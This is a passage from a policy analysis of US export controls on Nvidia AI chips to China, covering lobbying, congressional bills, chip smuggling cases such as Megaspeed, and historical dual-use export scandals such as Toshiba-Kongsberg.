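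| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Sold until the October 2023 rules |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3.4 | Sold until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | Licensed case by case in 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Not allowed; Congress may ban it by law |

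The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but moves data in and out of memory faster. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than doing calculations. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but surprisingly good for running them. It complied with the export rule, which measured that second ability badly.

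In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. On the day the story appeared, the government told Nvidia that it would need licences to export the chip to China. Huang kept lobbying, and in July the administration said it would grant them.

In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips in exchange for export licences. He said he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control statute bars the government from charging for licences. Nvidia told investors that the government hadn't turned the arrangement into a regulation.

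Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. China's internet regulator had summoned the company at the end of July over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to put location tracking in chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

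### The H200 and Nvidia's halt

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. The decision followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia didn't get everything it wanted. Trump had also considered allowing a weaker version of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, but key members of his cabinet opposed that, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

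The terms solved the export tax problem by making the charge legally a tax on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the country. BIS also capped total shipments and limited the policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which excluded Blackwell.

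The US government approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the approved volumes were huge. Far fewer chips reached the companies. Reuters reported in November 2026 that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wouldn't approve large-scale imports.

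On the assumptions used earlier, a company with 10,000 H200s would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could complete nearly 19 such runs at once in 90 days. They also have about a quarter more processing performance than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026, so if Beijing let them in, they would more than double the processing performance that Huawei alone could add in a year.

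The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion of sales in those accounts comes to about 90,000 chips, which fits reasonably well with several companies receiving 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or not at all.

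On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason. That day Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls, Technopolis News reported. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

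Nvidia declined sales that its own government allowed, but this may be only weak evidence of real supplier discretion. Beijing was already blocking most deliveries, so Nvidia may have given up few sales that it could actually have made. It could also easily afford to give them up, and after Huang's resignation it had good political reasons to be cautious. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing allowed deliveries and Nvidia still refused to sell.

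### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had tried to restrict these sales a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. In a shortage, some American customer is nearly always waiting, so the bill could have come close to banning those sales.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act hoped to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might fail alone. China hawks and AI safety advocates backed the GAIN AI Act, and so did Microsoft and Amazon, TTNews reported. Both companies buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have kept them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue. Nvidia replied that the bill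 would restrict competition and was unnecessary because its sales to China wouldn't deprive American customers of chips. That is hard to guarantee while chips are scarce, unless the chips for China come from production that nobody else wants.

The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, had long favoured selling more American chips to China. Huang went to Washington on 3 December 2025, and within days congressional leaders had left the act out of the defence bill.

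Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from about $640,000 in 2024 to at least $3.46 million in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million against the act, which is possible if he was including outside firms. But Microsoft and Amazon, which were on the losing side, spent about $10 million and $19 million on lobbying in 2024, though on many subjects. The president's support seems to have mattered much more than the money.

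Suppliers also don't form a single lobby in this fight. Microsoft and Amazon rent out AI chips, so a rule that keeps more chips in America is good for their business, even if it hurts suppliers that want to sell chips to China.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Banks tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, which he added to the Senate's version of the next defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in late September to remove or soften the China provisions. Leaders had removed the GAIN AI Act at the last stage, and they could have removed the AI Overwatch Act then too.

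A scandal then broke over Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips to China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" in Congress on limiting China's access, The Korea Times reported.

Some conservatives still objected, including Tiahrt (2026), who asked Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill and spare the American AI chip industry. But Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a *Politico* report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and he gave it shortly before opening the hearing where Huang testified.

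*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills in the package, based on Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, including the H200. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

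As of 4 December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the bills in the defence bill, but Congress hadn't yet passed it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wanted the defence spending too much to veto it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

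At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia had very little to lose from Huang's change of position, because the US government doesn't let it sell Blackwell chips to China and the company had already told investors to expect no revenue there. Opposing the bill would also have invited more questions about Megaspeed.

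An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would also expire in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be several years old. The H200 had been on the market for less than two years when Trump agreed to let China buy it. Unless Congress extends the ban, Nvidia could argue for selling Blackwell as it did for the H200, by saying that China would be getting an old chip.

### The MATCH Act and ASML

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give American allies 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. Washington could accept Nvidia's claim that refusing to sell chips helps Huawei and still slow Huawei down by depriving its factories of machines.

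SMIC already makes advanced chips with older ASML machines by printing each layer in several passes. Those machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so stopping service would gradually reduce what China's factories make now, whereas stopping new sales limits how fast they can grow.

ASML has much more at stake in China than Nvidia does. It expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, while China provided about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in Nvidia's latest quarter. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made a similar argument in January 2023, warning that if Chinese companies couldn't buy its lithography machines, they would develop their own. That will take them a long time, because the machines depend on mirrors, lasers and other parts that only a few specialist companies can make. The threat, though real, is therefore a weaker reason to sell machines now than it would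 be if China were close to succeeding.

Negotiators softened the part of the bill that worried ASML most. Faisal reported that an earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted tools in China, while the agreed version lets them apply for American permission. ASML gains from this, but so do the Dutch government and American officials who want something to bargain with, so it isn't clear who brought about the change. The licence requirement also gives ASML a reason to lobby each time it applies.

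### How much Nvidia's lobbying changed

The H200 approval is probably the best example so far of a supplier changing American policy. Many members of Congress opposed such sales, and the cabinet had resisted selling anything better, but Huang had pressed the president for months. Trump also wanted good relations with Xi and a share of the revenue, so he might have approved some sales without Huang. He seems less likely to have chosen the H200, at that time, if Nvidia had told him it didn't want to sell it.

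Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of raising the company's profits for years "by putting America's national security at risk", and said that his friends in the administration stood to make money from the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's claim that the sales help America could be true even if Nvidia profits from them, but officials should want evidence for it from people who have no financial stake in the sales.

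Nvidia's influence depended heavily on Trump's support, which it still has. During Huang's Senate hearing, Trump posted that Huang should be free to carry on if investigators found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Trump's support was enough to defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but a year later it hadn't stopped congressional leaders from agreeing to stricter measures.

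Nvidia had even less influence over Beijing. The company persuaded Washington to allow sales of the H20 and the H200 to China, but each time the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. For much of 2026, Chinese import policy limited the number of H200s reaching Chinese developers more than American export policy did.

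## Smuggled chips and what suppliers know about them

Chinese companies also obtain Nvidia chips that the US government never licensed. How much blame a supplier deserves depends on what it knew. It may have checked a buyer carefully and been deceived, noticed something odd and chosen not to ask, or knowingly sold chips that were going to China. Public arguments about Nvidia often fail to distinguish these cases, which need different remedies, such as better information for a supplier that was deceived and stronger incentives to investigate for one that chose not to ask.

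### Knowledge and red flags in export law

US export rules treat deliberate ignorance as a kind of knowledge. BIS's guidance normally lets an exporter take a customer's word about how it will use a product. But if there is a "red flag", a sign that the product may be headed for an illegal use or destination, the exporter must look into it. If doubts remain, the exporter must hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS.

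The standard warning signs include a buyer whose business has no use for the product, and one that turns down routine installation and maintenance. In May 2025 BIS added several for AI chips, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power to run the chips it ordered. Suppose a new company orders 5,000 chips for a building with a 1-megawatt supply. At 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would need 12.5 megawatts. An exporter that shipped them without asking about the shortfall would struggle to convince BIS that it did not know they were going elsewhere. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff not to discuss a customer's plans.

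The rules also forbid a company to service a product that it knows was exported illegally, so Nvidia can't lawfully repair a chip once it learns that the chip was smuggled into China.

### What a chip designer can see

Nvidia's chips often change hands several times before they reach a data centre. Each company in the chain knows its own customer but has little reason to tell Nvidia who that is, and may regard its customer list as a trade secret. Nvidia can ask who the final user is, but the answer may come from a company it has no contract with.

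Information can get lost even if nobody hides anything. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, imports its own servers and uses them in data centres it rents. A landlord in that position can see the racks but doesn't have the sales records, and Nvidia can't see the racks even if it has some of the records.

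Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company disappears. Nvidia's paperwork for such a sale could be in perfect order. Grunewald said shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

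Nvidia could still learn a good deal about its data-centre chips after selling them. Each chip has a serial number, so a repair request can reveal who has it. Software downloads reveal network addresses, though a careful smuggler can disguise these or copy the files from someone else. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is also meant to help.

A lack of repair requests can also be revealing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 900 such faults a year:

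220 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × 10,000 × 365 ≈ 900

A customer with that many chips that never asks for help may have excellent technicians, or it may be hiding where the chips are. But server makers often handle repairs, so Nvidia might need their records to spot such a customer. Owners of smuggled chips can also use other repair firms. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and one said it handled up to 500 a month.

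The most direct check is to visit the site, though even that can fail if the visitor only counts boxes.

### The charges against people tied to Supermicro

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people tied to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers through the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to fool inspectors, including Supermicro's own compliance staff. Prosecutors didn't charge Supermicro itself.

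If the allegations are true, some people at the company knew where the servers were going, but the colleagues whose job was to find out did not. Nvidia, one step further back in the supply chain, would have had even less chance of noticing. An inspector could have caught the trick by switching on a few servers and checking their serial numbers.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a good count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because they relied heavily on press reports of particular deals and had to guess how many deals went unreported.

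If all the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, the low estimate of 10,000 would fall well short of the 32,000 needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, while the high estimate of 140,000 would be enough for four such runs at once. But the chips would have to end up together. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers are much less useful for training a frontier model, though they can still run finished ones.

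The *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to Transformer. At $35,000 each, that is about 29,000 chips, or roughly 115,000 a year. Smugglers charge a premium, so the true number was probably lower. This estimate is close to Grunewald and Fist's median, but the match is weak confirmation because both figures depend on what people in the trade tell reporters.

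Criminal cases give a rough lower limit on the scale of chip smuggling. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Not all cases involve large networks; The National (2025) reported an indictment of four people, two of them US citizens, on charges of conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally.

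### From "no evidence" to the Senate hearing

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that press reports linked to chips smuggled to DeepSeek. That May, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and was too heavy to carry off by hand, but smugglers can hire freight companies to move equipment that heavy.

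By then, Huang also knew that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. He testified in December 2026 that he had learned of the investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). That knowledge is hard to reconcile with such a flat denial, although an investigation isn't proof and he may have expected it to come to nothing.

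Jensen Huang's position changed within a few days. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him under oath for about 11 hours. His prepared statement said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, "to the best of my knowledge" (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). During the interview he said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which had called him partly because of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. There he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

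Huang still denies that Nvidia knowingly sold chips to smugglers. In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. But a company can be aware of a high probability that a customer is a smuggler without believing it, and export law counts that awareness as knowledge. So even if Huang's denial is sincere, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia knew in the legal sense.

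### Megaspeed

*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the Department of Justice. In May 2025, the month of Huang's "no evidence" remark, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department announced no charges against Megaspeed in its November 2026 statement.

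Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But the ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether either company had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

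Later that month BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its GPUs, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). An inventory whose serial numbers matched Nvidia's sales records would dispel much of the suspicion about smuggling, but it wouldn't show who had been using the chips remotely.

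NPR reported that, according to information that came out at the Senate hearing, Nvidia learned that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. This was some time after Huang learned of the US investigation. Megaspeed's reluctance was a clear warning sign, and from then on Nvidia had a duty to ask questions and could no longer rely on Megaspeed's assurances. Nvidia did eventually stop selling to Megaspeed, so the important questions are how long that took and how much it sold in the meantime.

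Huang didn't know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The head of a company that large can't remember every customer, but he had 27 days to prepare for questions about this one. He said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance. Teter testified that he told Huang about the block on Megaspeed "right away", while Huang said he found out "quite a bit later" (Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026)). The contradiction matters more for Huang than for Nvidia, because Nvidia can hardly claim it didn't know what its general counsel knew.

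Nvidia's public position was also odd, because in November 2026 it still said that the diversion claims against Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025, even though it had kept the company on its block list the whole time. A supplier sure of a big customer's innocence would normally want to sell to it again, though Nvidia may just have been cautious while prosecutors were at work.

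### Weak incentives or an impossible job

Nvidia calls its block on Megaspeed voluntary. BIS can require a licence for shipments to a particular customer by sending the supplier an "is informed" letter. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, Gioino reported. That would make the block a rare case of a supplier turning down sales it could lawfully have made. However, Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, when further sales might have been illegal anyway because of what it knew. It still stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

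Critics think suppliers have too little reason to look for smuggling. Nvidia gets paid whether or not someone later smuggles its chips, but the money involved is fairly small. At $35,000 each, 140,000 smuggled chips would have brought in $4.9 billion, less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Nvidia could have sold many of them to someone else. Nvidia is probably deterred more by what an investigation might find, because each confirmed case strengthens the argument for measures it has resisted, such as the Chip Security Act. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she couldn't tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The difference matters legally because only wilful blindness counts as knowledge.

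Huang's answer is that no company can stop smuggling alone. Singapore's experience supports this, because Nvidia's compliance team will struggle to trace servers if a police force can't. Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The police could impound passports and question suspects, but they needed records from other countries to find out whether the servers had left Malaysia. The investigation was still open 21 months later, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026).

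The same account shows how much depends on suppliers. The ministry says that Supermicro gave the police only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests for help from American officials produced little. The US government doesn't seem to have shared much with Nvidia either. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration didn't tell the company about its concerns. Singapore and the United States are setting up a mechanism to help enforce the chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

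Nvidia can insist on seeing a customer's chips before selling it more without a government's help, even though Huang is right that it can't follow every server across three countries. If Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off as soon as the company resisted inspection, and had told server makers to do the same, Megaspeed would have had to turn to the second-hand market or slower chips. That would have kept some chips out of China if Megaspeed was diverting them. Otherwise, the loss would have fallen mainly on Megaspeed, because Nvidia had other customers waiting.

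## How earlier suppliers of dual-use technology behaved

Makers of machine tools, supercomputers, satellites and chemicals faced Nvidia's problem long before AI chips existed. Their products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and the companies had to decide how far to comply with limits on who could buy them. Courts, auditors and intelligence agencies have since worked out much of what these companies knew, but they haven't yet done so for the companies that sold chips to Megaspeed.

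### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make quieter propellers, it needed Western milling machines, which the United States and its allies had agreed through a committee called COCOM not to sell to communist countries. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes COCOM as a gentlemen's agreement, with no treaty and no way to punish a member that ignored it.

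A Soviet trade organisation approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the organisation four machines for $17.4 million, and two years later it sold four more for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned weapons maker, supplied computers to guide the first four. Those machines could control nine movements, or "axes", at once, and COCOM banned exports of machines with more than two. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that its machines had two axes and would go to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, but no official noticed that it didn't match the export permit.

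Both companies wanted the business badly. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy. Many European engineers also thought COCOM's rules existed mainly to protect American industry. Lawyers whom Toshiba Corporation later hired to investigate its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, found that the subsidiary's most senior managers had knowingly approved the sales, the Christian Science Monitor reported.

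By one account, an employee of a trading firm in the deal exposed the scheme by writing to COCOM in December 1985, after trying and failing to blackmail the others involved. When the United States raised the matter a year later, Japan used information from Toshiba to reject the complaint, according to a chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Japan admitted the violation only in 1987, after the American press had reported it. Governments that investigate chip smuggling face the same problem of relying on the company they suspect, because it often holds the best records.

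The US Senate voted 92 to 5 in June 1987 to ban all Toshiba imports for two to five years. Toshiba's American sales were $2.6 billion a year, more than 90 times the value of the Soviet machine contracts. Hundreds of American electronics companies depended on Toshiba's parts and lobbied for leniency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. The printer maker Dataproducts said that without Toshiba's engine "we wouldn't have a laser printer". Toshiba also paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, though the firm said most of this went on an internal investigation and a new export-control plan.

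Congress eventually banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm. It also barred the US government from buying from the parent companies for three years, with many exemptions. Government purchases from Toshiba came to about $100 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. Lobbying was only one reason for the softer sanctions. The Reagan administration thought a ban would make Japan less willing to tighten its controls, and Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, adds that the US military didn't want to lose Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

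Bown reports that the Japanese courts fined Toshiba Machine just $15,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, they couldn't punish the company for selling the machines because a three-year time limit had passed, so they convicted it over parts and software it had supplied afterwards. The Japanese government also barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it over $100 million in sales.

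Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. Some of the people who stressed the damage also wanted more money for submarines. Toshiba pointed out that French milling machines were already in the Soviet Union when its own arrived. American officials replied that Soviet submarines had become quiet only after Toshiba's machines were installed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

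Exposure changed how Toshiba behaved. Its chairman and president resigned, and it ran full-page apologies in dozens of American newspapers. Japan promised to increase its team of export inspectors from 34 to 80, and other Japanese companies, including Nissan, began checking their own exports. But Toshiba most feared losing its American market, and that threat fell on the parent company. Managers at a subsidiary had made the decision, and they may never have considered that risk.

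### American supercomputer makers

In the 1990s US export rules measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of the TPP measure for AI chips. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a company in 1993 needed a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From March 2002 it could send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Russia or China without one. The limit had risen nearly a thousandfold, but much of the increase only kept up with the technology, because the world's fastest computer became several hundred times faster over roughly the same period.

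Computer makers argued that tight limits would only give sales to foreign rivals. A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments supported them, concluding that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. The government relied on the study when it raised the limits in January 1996.

In *Export Controls*, Johnson (1998) of GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that the Stanford study had offered no real evidence that such computers were uncontrollable and had never examined what countries like China could do with them. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market, and they also had to obey American rules. Manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries of most concern, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. However, GAO asked them after the limits had gone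 up, so their answer is weaker evidence about what the earlier, stricter rules had cost them.

The 1996 rules also made exporters responsible for working out what kind of buyer they had. In Russia or China, a civilian buyer could have a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military or nuclear buyer needed a licence for anything above 2,000. Licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997.

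In the autumn of 1996, the Californian company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without applying for a licence. Its competitors IBM and Hewlett-Packard had applied for licences to sell to the same laboratory, and the US government refused both. This is close to an ideal test of how much a supplier's own choices matter, since three companies faced the same customer under the same rules and only one made the sale. If Silicon Graphics had applied, the government would almost certainly have refused it too, and the laboratory wouldn't have got those computers.

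Silicon Graphics (1997) said that the buyer, a laboratory, had promised to use the computers for environmental research and work on reactor safety. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted to errors of judgment in "not asking the right questions". In *Testimony*, a statement to a House subcommittee, the law professor Milhollin (1997) called this explanation a fairy tale. A 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons". Milhollin also blamed the department for refusing to send computer makers a list of such sites, which it did because it didn't want to name those in friendly countries. Milhollin argued that under these rules an exporter earned more by not looking into its buyers.

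The US government might never have learned of the purchase if Russia's atomic energy minister hadn't boasted about it at a press conference in January 1997. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty six years later and agreed to pay about $1.2 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. IBM's record was mixed, because one of its subsidiaries had sold computers to a different Russian weapons laboratory. A judge fined that subsidiary $8.5 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*, 1998), which was about an hour's revenue for IBM as a whole.

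Congress responded by making exporters announce each planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, which gave the government ten days to object. It also ordered officials to check every such computer after delivery. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind. Johnson also noted that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

Nobody properly measured the harm from these sales. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that nuclear weapons programmes in China, India and Pakistan could benefit from such computers, but by then the looser rules were more than two years old. Commerce replied that computers weren't a "choke point" for military production. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have. Russia and China had that data, so the sales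 probably helped them more than they would have helped a country new to nuclear weapons.

### Satellite makers and lost market share

American satellite makers needed rockets, and Chinese ones were cheap but unreliable. Launches failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate. Rockets that launch satellites have a lot in common with long-range missiles, so members of the Senate Intelligence Committee worried that the engineers' advice could make Chinese missiles more accurate and reliable, including those aimed at the United States.

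A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated Loral and Hughes. Just before the committee's findings came out, *Cox Panel* (Sietzen, 1999) reported that the committee would accuse both companies of knowingly breaking the law to get better rockets for their own satellites. Loral denied helping China's missile programme. It agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. By then China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. It is unclear how much of that was due to American advice.

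Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department in March 1999. The State Department treated satellites and their parts as weapons, so an American company needed the department's permission even to sell to a close ally. According to widely quoted figures, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before the change to about 50% a few years later. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, marketed satellites as free of controlled American parts and launched them on Chinese rockets, but later acknowledged that they contained some. In 2012 Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to Commerce Department licensing, but kept the ban on sending them to China.

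This is industry's best case against tight limits, although the controls weren't the only cause. Demand for satellites collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2001, and European manufacturers had been improving for years. Still, a customer that can buy a similar satellite without months of American paperwork has an obvious reason to do so, and European companies advertised this advantage.

Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, is a similar cautionary example. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). While Caterpillar waited for export licences, its Japanese rival Komatsu took most of the business, and Caterpillar didn't get it back when the US government lifted the sanctions.

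Caterpillar and the satellite makers each lost customers to a foreign company that was ready to deliver a comparable product. American supercomputer makers had no such competitor in Russia or China. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox report, found that China had no real supercomputer industry of its own. The argument that export controls lose sales to foreign companies is therefore weaker where no foreign company can offer a comparable product. Much of the damage from the 1999 satellite rules also came from burdening sales to allies, which a government can avoid while still blocking sales to a rival country.

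### Chemical companies and the weapons treaty

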